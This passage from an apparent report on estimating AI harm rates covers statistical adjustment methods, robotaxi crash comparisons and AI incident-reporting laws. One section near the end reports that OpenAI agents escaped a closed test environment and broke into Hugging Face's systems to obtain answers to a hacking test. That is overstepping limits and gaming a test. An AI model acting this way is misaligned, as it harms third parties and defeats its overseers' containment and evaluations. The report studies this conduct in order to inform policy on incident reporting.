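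A fixed pre-AI baseline avoids the drift but becomes harder to estimate each year, because nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies and case studies, adjusts them with expert advice, and estimates how much risk language models add. It notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk as a difference rather than a ratio, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

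### Confounders

The rest of this section concerns comparisons between groups of systems, where the main difficulty is that the groups differ in more than the flagged feature. A *confounder* is something other than that feature which affects harm and differs between the groups. The task is the most obvious one. In this hypothetical example, severe harm occurs once per million writing sessions and ten times per million sessions of system administration, whichever group of models people use:

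| | Flagged class | Reference group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing sessions | 2 million | 8 million |
| Harms in writing | 2 | 8 |
| Administration sessions | 8 million | 2 million |
| Harms in administration | 80 | 20 |
| All harms | 82 | 28 |
| Harms per million sessions | 8.2 | 2.8 |

The crude rate ratio is 8.2 / 2.8 = 2.9, but within each task the ratio is exactly 1. The crude rates differ only because people use the flagged class more often for dangerous tasks.

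Capability is harder to deal with, because it can bias the comparison in either direction. A weaker model may make more mistakes when it works on someone's behalf, but it is also less useful to a criminal. In *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from biomedical studies, four open-weight models with access to data and tools passed an average of 70% of the tasks, against 89% for four closed models. The groups overlap a little: the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 76% and the closed GPT-6 Luna 75%, so an analyst could reasonably pair them. The other three closed models have no open-weight equivalent on this test, because each passed more than 93% and the best open-weight model passed 81%.

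Models matched on capability tend to have different release dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A new open-weight model's closest match is therefore likely to be an older closed model, which has had more time to accumulate incidents and may have lost its keenest users to a successor. Counting both models' harms and use over the same months removes some of this difference, but not the change in users.

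Users differ in skill, money and intentions. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors alone would cost at least $200,000 for someone running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B privately. Small models run on a laptop. Depending on the model, a comparison of private and hosted use could therefore compare large companies with small ones, or hobbyists with businesses.

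The deployer, the company that builds a model into a product, may add filters, require human approval or limit what the system can access. A bank will probably add more of these safeguards than a start-up, whichever model it chooses. Language matters because developers adapt open-weight models to languages that the large companies serve poorly, and safeguards may well be weaker in those languages. Language can also affect the reporting probability, since an incident that only a local newspaper covers is less likely to reach an international database.

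### When matching removes the effect

Matching on everything that affects harm would remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure, because the flagged feature causes harm partly through some of those variables. Such variables are called *mediators*. For open models, they can include the five distinguishing properties that Kapoor and colleagues list: more people can get access, users can customise the model and run it locally, and the developer cannot withdraw it or easily monitor its use.

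Suppose, hypothetically, that any model causes 2 severe harms per million sessions with its safeguards intact and 20 with its safeguards removed. Users have removed them in 20% of open-weight sessions and 1% of closed ones. The overall rates are

open: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per million

closed: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.18 per million

The ratio is about 2.6, but it falls to 1 if we compare only sessions with the same safeguards. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with writing and administration, but here the crude ratio is the better answer. If safeguards differ because public weights make them easier to remove, that difference is a large part of what a legislator wants to know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

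Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on what causes what, which the data alone can't show and which can differ between studies. Capability is mostly a confounder when we compare open and closed models, since a developer's budget and skill affect it before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. For agents it is partly a mediator. In *BioStudyBench*, giving the same models data and tools raised their pass rates by 32 to 55 percentage points. Matching each agent with an equally capable chatbot would remove that gain from the comparison, along with any harm it makes possible.

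Safeguards can be confounders and mediators at the same time. The filters that a bank adds because it is a bank are a confounder, while a user's removal of refusals from downloaded weights is a mediator. A good working rule is to match on factors that were fixed before the flagged feature could affect them, such as a company's sector, its intended task and the model's capability at release.

A study can match on a mediator to find out how much of the effect passes through it. In the hypothetical example, matching on safeguards shows that their removal accounts for the whole difference, which would help someone design safeguards that are harder to remove. But the matched ratio of 1 would not be evidence that releasing weights is harmless.

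### Stratification and standardisation

*Stratification* means dividing the sessions by a confounder and comparing the groups within each division, as the example did with tasks. *Standardisation* then combines the results by giving both groups the same mix. If wₖ is the share of task k in the chosen mix and bₖ is a group's rate of harm on that task, then

standardised rate = Σ wₖ × bₖ

With half the sessions in each task, both groups have a rate of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per million, so the ratio is 1.

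A company that sells both an agent and a chatbot could do this with its own logs if it recorded harms and sessions by task. If it knew the agent's harms only as a total, it could use an indirect version: multiply the agent's sessions on each task by the chatbot's harm rate on that task, then add the results. The sum is the number of harms to expect if the two were equally dangerous. In the example, this is 2 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 82, the same as the number that occurred.

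The combined figure can mislead if the ratio varies between tasks. Suppose the flagged class causes 3 harms per million writing sessions, compared with 1 for the reference group, and 8 per million administration sessions, compared with 10. With the flagged class's mix of tasks, the standardised ratio is 7.0 / 8.2 = 0.85. With the reference group's mix, it is 4.0 / 2.8 = 1.43. Both ratios are correct, but reporting only one would hide that the flagged class causes harm more often in writing and less often in administration.

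Tasks within a broad category can also differ. "System administration" covers both resetting a password and reconfiguring a bank's firewall, and one group of models may do more of the firewall work. Finer categories soon leave too little data in each. Six confounders with four levels each make 4,096 combinations, most of which would contain no severe harms.

### Matching and propensity scores

Exact matching pairs individual cases instead of dividing up totals. To study the effect of running a model privately, a researcher could pair each company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines with one that uses the same model through a monitored host. Paired companies would have the same size, sector, language and main task. The researcher would then compare how many severe harms the two groups suffered per million sessions. This requires data on the confounders, usage and harms for every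 company.

With many confounders, few companies will have an exact partner. A *propensity score* reduces the confounders to one number, which is the probability that a case belongs to the flagged class given its confounders:

e(x) = P(flagged | x)

In the example with two tasks, e is 0.8 for administration and 0.2 for writing, which are the flagged class's shares of the sessions for each task. When there are more confounders, an analyst estimates the score with a statistical model and pairs cases whose scores are close. The two companies in a pair may still differ, perhaps in both size and sector, but the two groups of companies should be similar on average. The analyst has to check that they are, since a poor model of the score leaves them unbalanced.

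Neither kind of matching corrects for confounders that nobody recorded. A company may run a model privately because its data are unusually sensitive, which would make any leak worse, or because it wants to do something a host would forbid. Matching also drops cases that have no match. If every hospital in the sample ran its model privately, none would have a match, and the result would not apply to hospitals.

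Even close matching does not correct for unequal reporting. If monitored hosts detect a larger share of harms than private users do, private use will look safer than it is.

### Matched case-control sampling

Severe harms are rare, so following enough companies to see some of them can be impractical. A *case-control study* begins with the harms. For each one, the researcher finds one or more comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong, and then checks which sessions used the flagged class. The result is an *odds ratio*:

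odds ratio = odds that a harmful session used the flagged class / odds that a harmless session did

In the example, 82 of the 110 harmful sessions used the flagged class, so the odds are 82 / 28 = 2.9. Harmless sessions were split evenly, so their odds are 1 and the odds ratio is 2.9, the same as the crude rate ratio. Within administration, the odds are 80 / 20 = 4 for harmful sessions and also 4 for harmless ones, so the odds ratio is 1. The odds ratio is very close to the rate ratio here because harm is so rare that harmless sessions have almost the same mix as all sessions.

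When each harmful session is matched with one harmless session, the odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the harmful session used the flagged class, divided by the number in which only the harmless one did. Pairs in which both sessions used the flagged class, or neither did, are not counted. If the two numbers were 30 and 15, the odds ratio would be 2.

A matched case-control design is attractive for open-weight models because it doesn't require a figure for their total use, which nobody knows. A researcher could collect cases in which an AI system destroyed a company's live data, find similar companies that used AI for the same work in the same month without such a loss, and ask both groups which model they used. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that researchers have already used this design to study road accidents involving automated cars.

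The harmless sessions must come from the same population as the harmful ones, and such a study could easily get this wrong. Private users of open-weight models may be less willing to answer questions about ordinary use, which would make the flagged class too rare among the harmless sessions and the odds ratio too high. The ratio will also be too high if journalists report harms from open-weight models more readily. An odds ratio alone doesn't give the base rates, so we can't tell from it how many harms there are to prevent.

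### Reweighting

*Reweighting* keeps all the sessions but counts some more heavily, so that the two groups come to resemble each other. One common method gives each session in the flagged class a weight of 1 / e and each session in the reference group a weight of 1 / (1 − e). In the example:

| | Sessions | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, writing | 2 million | 5 | 10 million | 10 |
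| Flagged, administration | 8 million | 1.25 | 10 million | 100 |
| Reference, writing | 8 million | 1.25 | 10 million | 10 |
| Reference, administration | 2 million | 5 | 10 million | 100 |

Both groups now have 110 weighted harms in 20 million weighted sessions, or 5.5 per million, the same as after standardisation. The score's advantage over standardisation is that it can account for many confounders at once. A host that serves both open-weight and closed models could use its logs to weight the two sets of sessions until they matched in task, language, type of customer and month.

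Weighting becomes unstable when some kinds of session are very rare in one group. If only 1% of the sessions in one language used the flagged class, each would have a weight of 100, and a single severe harm among them would count as a hundred. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but then the groups no longer match fully. If no session in that language used the flagged class, weighting can't be used to compare the groups in that language.

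### Before and after, with a control group

Sometimes the flagged feature arrives on a known date. A company might let its coding agent run commands without asking for approval from March onwards, or move from a monitored host to running the same weights itself. Comparing its harms before and after the change removes confounders that stay constant, such as the company's sector. It doesn't remove anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new version of the model or a wave of attacks. A control group of companies that did not make the switch helps with this:

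effect = (switchers' rate after / before) / (controls' rate after / before)

The researcher needs data on harms and use for both groups in both periods. The key assumption is that, without the switch, both groups' harm rates would have changed in the same proportion. With data from several earlier periods, the researcher can check whether the rates moved together before the switch, though they could still have diverged later even without it.

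Comparing proportional changes and comparing absolute changes can give opposite answers if the groups start at different rates. Suppose the switchers' rate rises from 2 to 4 harms per million sessions while the controls' rises from 10 to 15. The switchers' rate doubled and the controls' grew by half, so the formula gives 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, which suggests that the switch increased harm. But the switchers' rate rose by only 2 per million and the controls' by 5, which suggests that the switch reduced harm. Choosing controls that start at a similar rate largely avoids the problem.

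A company may also switch to a monitored host because it has just had a serious breach. Its record will then probably improve whether or not the monitoring works.

### Regression to the mean

A group we select for an unusually bad record will usually do better afterwards, even if nothing about it changes. This effect, *regression to the mean*, applies to any class that authorities flag because of a recent run of incidents.

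Suppose 100 models are equally dangerous and equally used, and the expected number of severe incidents is 4 per model per year. By chance, some will have 2 and some 7. If a regulator flags every model with 8 or more, it will flag about five models, with an average of 8.7 incidents each. The expected number for each flagged model the following year is still 4. The regulator would see incidents among these models fall by more than half and could easily credit the new controls.

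Choosing the flagged group by its incident counts also distorts comparisons within a single year. The flagged models average 8.7 incidents, more than twice the average for the rest, even though the two groups have the same true rate. Matching on task, users and capability would not remove this bias, because it comes from using the same incidents to choose the group and to judge it.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the period that led to the flag and compare the groups on later data. But a flag can also change the later data, because it can lead to new controls, which reduce harm, and to closer attention from journalists, which increases reports. For a study of the controls, a good reference group would be models that had an equally bad year but were not flagged, perhaps because they were in another country.

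If only the original period is available, an analyst can move each model's count part of the way towards the average:

expected count = s × observed count + (1 − s) × average count

Here s is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences in danger rather than chance. If s is 0.5 and the average is 4 incidents, the best forecast for a model with 10 incidents this year is about 7 next year. When all the models are equally dangerous, as in the regulator's case, s is 0 and the best forecast for each is the average.

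The bias can arise when a class is flagged after a few widely reported attacks, and those attacks shouldn't count as evidence in the comparison. Flags unrelated to past incidents, such as the AI Act's compute threshold, avoid this problem.

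## What does a well-matched comparison look like?

Researchers can compare driverless cars with a reference group more fairly than they can any other AI system. Companies that run them in the United States must report crashes to the government, and one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. Police and highway records cover crashes and miles driven for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, used these records to show that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

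### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. The current version of its order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives a company five days to report a crash if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. The duty begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. The reporting probability for driverless cars should therefore be close to 1, at least for crashes that hurt someone.

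The order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published counts are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company runs or how far they drive. The counts are also hard to compare over time. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that since June 2025, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hit its car and did less than $1,000 of damage. A drop in reports after that date would therefore be poor evidence of safer driving.

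### Waymo and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with everyone who drove in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so the study left out human drivers' freeway crashes and freeway miles.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
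| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash involvements | 64 | 900,509 |
| Miles | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Involvements per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

A crash involvement is one vehicle in one crash, regardless of who was to blame, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 involvements.

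The rate ratio is 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32. If crashes occur independently, a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average of about 49.3 to 81.7 (the 95% interval for a Poisson count). Dividing by 50 million miles gives a rate of 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles. The human count is so large that chance barely affects it, and Teoh and colleagues give an interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio.

The results vary a good deal by city:

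| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are compatible with a rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so we can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure. In San Francisco the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.3, and its upper end is only just below the human rate.

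Waymo and the human drivers drove in different mixes of cities, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. At the human crash rate in each city, Waymo's miles would be expected to produce 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo's rate of crashes in which someone was hurt was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. Waymo's figure is based on 14 crashes, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.11 to 0.32. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. Only two of the 64 crashes caused an injury rated as serious, and none was fatal. At the human rate, a fleet would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so one exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of being involved in none. The study is therefore good evidence about crashes and injuries in general, but weak evidence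 about deaths.

### Making the reports comparable

During the study period, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report far less, and around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

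Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, along with two that had unusable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment counted as a yes, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three authors had to agree on the answer, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't.

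This question deals with two problems at once, because it takes account of the legal threshold and of people's habit of not reporting crashes above it. It is also subjective, and the result depends on it heavily:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 84% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
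| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Only a very large coding error would overturn the study's result, even though dividing Waymo's raw reports by mileage would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo would need about 203 countable crashes to match the human rate, so the authors would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 they rejected, or 45%. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes rejected across all companies. With that share of Waymo's rejected crashes added back, its rate would still be 44% below the human one.

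News-based counts need the same care. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* finds 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles in news reports, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for US drivers, but it warns that the news reports include near misses and software faults.

The comparison could not include the other operators because they did not publish adequate mileage. Cruise, which stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, had 41 comparable driverless crashes. Its cars crashed less often than the study's human average only if they drove more than about 10 million miles without a driver. Tesla has since reported 3.11 million driverless miles for January to mid-October 2026, but AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* notes that this total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

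### Which human drivers?

Waymo's own comparison uses a human reference rate for San Francisco of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used in the IIHS study. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police and multiplies the human rate by about 1.5 to compensate. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the streets its cars use most. IIHS made neither adjustment, and its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's driverless cars did not run.

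If the streets of San Francisco itself are more dangerous than those in the wider area, the 35% reduction is an underestimate. The comparison may also be biased the other way, because slower roads tend to have milder crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody had mileage by speed limit, so the two groups couldn't be matched on it.

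Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Teoh and colleagues accept that their benchmark includes drunk and inattentive drivers. They think comparing robotaxis with people as they actually drive answers a different question from comparing them with people at their best. The first comparison is probably more useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since the rides would replace ordinary driving. The objection about old cars is easier to test, and insurance data suggest that using newer cars as the benchmark would not change the result much.

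### Insurance claims and earlier studies

Insurance claims avoid the police threshold, because crashes in both groups enter the data when someone makes a claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues of 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. The study found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, which are rates 88% and 92% lower than those of human drivers in the same areas. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven cars, the rates were 86% and 90% lower. Two injury claims is a very small number, but human drivers would have produced about 25 over the same distance.

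Waymo published that study, and its researchers also produced the two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. The first found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's website now extends the analysis to 271 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The last figure, which is the most relevant to severe harm, represents about 3 crashes where Waymo's human benchmark predicts 58. That difference is far larger than chance could explain, but it depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark.

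Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the IIHS study is valuable partly because an outside group did it. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. Jang found a reason to be careful with those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model reading the company's accounts reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them, despite instructions to ignore fault. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same accounts.

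Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) used a matched case-control design. According to Jang's summary, they compared 2,100 accidents involving automated cars with 35,113 involving human drivers and found that the automated cars had lower odds of an accident in most matched conditions. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when their odds were 5.25 times as high, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as high. The automated group included both driverless systems and driver assistance, which a person has to supervise, so the results don't describe either type alone. The data also covered accidents but not mileage, so the ratio for dawn and dusk could be high simply because the automated cars did a larger share of their driving then than human drivers did.

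### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang's own study compares the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include Cruise and every other company that files reports. Jang used a language model to sort 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Two differences held however Jang defined a reportable crash. Compared with human drivers' crashes, the share involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, and the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

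A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not mean a lower rate of them. If driverless cars had twice as many crashes of every other kind, the share would fall even if the rate of single-vehicle crashes stayed the same. For Waymo, the mileage data show that the rate was also lower, by 85% in the IIHS study.

A method called *quasi-induced exposure* goes further and uses some of the crashes themselves to estimate exposure. In a rear-end collision, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. Being struck is largely a matter of being on the road, so the number of times a group of cars is struck can stand in for how much it drives:

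relative striking rate = (driverless striking / driverless struck) / (human striking / human struck)

In the national sample, the ratio for human drivers is 1. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

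The method assumes that driverless cars get struck as often per mile as other cars. If they braked abruptly and got struck twice as often, the true relative rate would be 0.24 instead of 0.12. We can check this assumption for Waymo using mileage. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead twice and were struck 13 times, which gives 2 / 13 = 0.15. But they were struck only 0.60 times as often per mile as human drivers. Correcting for that gives 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09, the ratio IIHS found directly from mileage. The assumption therefore seems to make Waymo look slightly worse than it is, although the interval for the 0.60 just includes 1.

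### Towed cars and empty cars

Two features of robotaxi fleets distort how severe their crashes appear, in opposite directions.

Tows, which analysts often treat as a sign of a serious crash, can overstate the severity of crashes involving driverless cars. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only problem is a sensor knocked out of line. In Jang's full set of 2,450 crashes, the driverless car was the only vehicle towed in 791, and the other vehicle was the only one towed in 159. Damage can't explain this difference, since the driverless car was more often the stationary one that got hit. Counting any tow as severe puts 1,052 of the crashes above Jang's severity threshold, while counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves 384. Reversing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share as they do for human drivers under the first definition, but there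 are none above the threshold under the second.

Driverless crashes look milder partly because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found injuries in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars, but in 44% of driverless crashes when the car had passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, though the occupied trips may also have differed in route or time of day.

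Whether to adjust for empty seats depends on the question. If we want to know how many people a robotaxi fleet injures per mile, an empty seat is a mediator and we should not adjust for it, because running without a driver is part of what makes a car a robotaxi. If we want to know how well the software drives, we should compare occupied cars. A rough adjustment to the IIHS figures, counting unknown injuries as injuries, changes Waymo's reduction from 75% to 66%, so empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

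### What carries over to language models

The IIHS method for equalising thresholds would work for coding agents. A researcher could take every reported case in which an agent deleted data and ask whether the company would have recorded it if an employee had done the same. The distortions also have counterparts. A company that suspends an agent after any odd behavior resembles a fleet operator towing a scratched car, and an agent working in a test environment resembles an empty car. Quasi-induced exposure might have an equivalent too, since network outages presumably interrupt each agent in proportion to how much it runs.

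Equivalent data for AI models are much harder to find. A mile is roughly the same unit for a robotaxi and a human driver on the same street, but sessions and tool calls are not fixed units. Crashes leave damage and usually a second party who knows about it, whereas a company may never discover that someone used a model to steal its files. There are also no police records of how many serious mistakes office workers make per task.

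Waymo also operates every car in its fleet, so it can know about nearly all its crashes and miles. Nobody can track an open-weight model that completely. Open-weight models are more like driver assistance in privately owned cars, which the same federal order covers. NHTSA says a manufacturer may not learn of a crash in one of these cars unless the owner contacts it, and that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. A similar order for language models would have the same weakness, because developers of open-weight models have no logs of private use to search.

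## How much harm goes unreported, and can estimates be corrected for it?

Nobody knows what share of the severe harm from AI models reaches a public record. New reporting laws will reveal little of this harm, because they cover few developers, set a high threshold of harm and keep the reports confidential. When researchers compared one news-based database with compulsory reports on autonomous cars in California, the two were barely correlated. Several methods correct for missing reports, but each needs outside information or assumptions that are hard to defend for language models.

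### What the law requires

The European Union and three American states oblige developers of the most powerful models to report serious harm. The states are California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main terms of three of these laws, as of December 2026, are:

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
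| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems; developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, defined by the resources that went into training |
| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or after loss of control; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Same as California |
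| Deadline | Without undue delay, for general-purpose models | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Are reports public? | No | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Start | Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an agent wiped out a company's data at a cost of $900 million and nobody was hurt, that would not count as a catastrophe. A developer's incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include how much people use the model, so the reports alone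 can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Every developer above the compute threshold must report, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million face a fine for failing to do so.

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, but California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. For now, the public can't tell how many reports the state has received, if any.

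New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect in January. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry, describes fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and an exemption for academic research at accredited universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state rules with federal ones. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

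In Europe, providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Insiders can also report to the AI Office anonymously, and companies that build on a model can complain to it about the model's developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers.

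### What falls outside the rules

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that none of the three state laws clearly required OpenAI to report this incident. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, at minimum an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and that the deception show materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think it is arguable whether the incident met the first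 two conditions, and that the third is the hardest to meet. They object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether to report it, when the purpose of a report is to get that information.

Reporting duties in Europe are also unclear. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

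Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law misses agents and open-weight models. Training compute is a poor guide to what an agent can do, which also depends on its autonomy, tools and deployment setting. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't easily observe incidents. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on autonomy, tools and setting, and extend reporting to the whole supply chain, including companies that host or deploy models.

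They are only partly right about agents, because the law covers agents built on frontier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on some of OpenAI's most powerful models, and the harm threshold, rather than the compute threshold, probably kept the attack outside the state laws. Their point about open weights is stronger. SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, but its 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer without logs may never discover it.

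Matias and Zhang also cite a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. It ran on publicly available models and adapted as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have to report it only if the model was above the compute threshold, the damage was bad enough and the developer found out.

### A news database against compulsory reports

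California requires companies that test autonomous cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database over the 85 months ending in February 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the companies reported between 0 and 22 collisions.

The news-based database did not show when collisions became more common, though it could have done so while missing most of them if it had missed a steady share. The correlation between its monthly counts and the compulsory ones was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the news-based count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the compulsory one. Because news reports often arrive late, the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The best correlation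 was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

They then used each series to sort the months into phases of risk, such as "Rapid Expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, against the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a simpler form of the agreement score used for the severity ratings, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and no month was in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase according to the compulsory reports. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

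The test makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database includes some incidents from outside California and some involving human-supervised Teslas, while the compulsory reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. Low counts also weaken any correlation. Suppose companies reported an average of 9 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and every collision had the same 7% chance of entering the database. The expected correlation would be only about 0.42. The actual correlation is well below that, which suggests that the chance of a collision entering the database changed considerably over time.

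People who know the industry can learn more from the same entries. The researchers could tell from the news reports alone when Waymo and Cruise arrived in California and when Cruise left. But those events mainly reflect changes in exposure, not in how dangerous the cars were.

### Why unequal reporting matters more than low reporting

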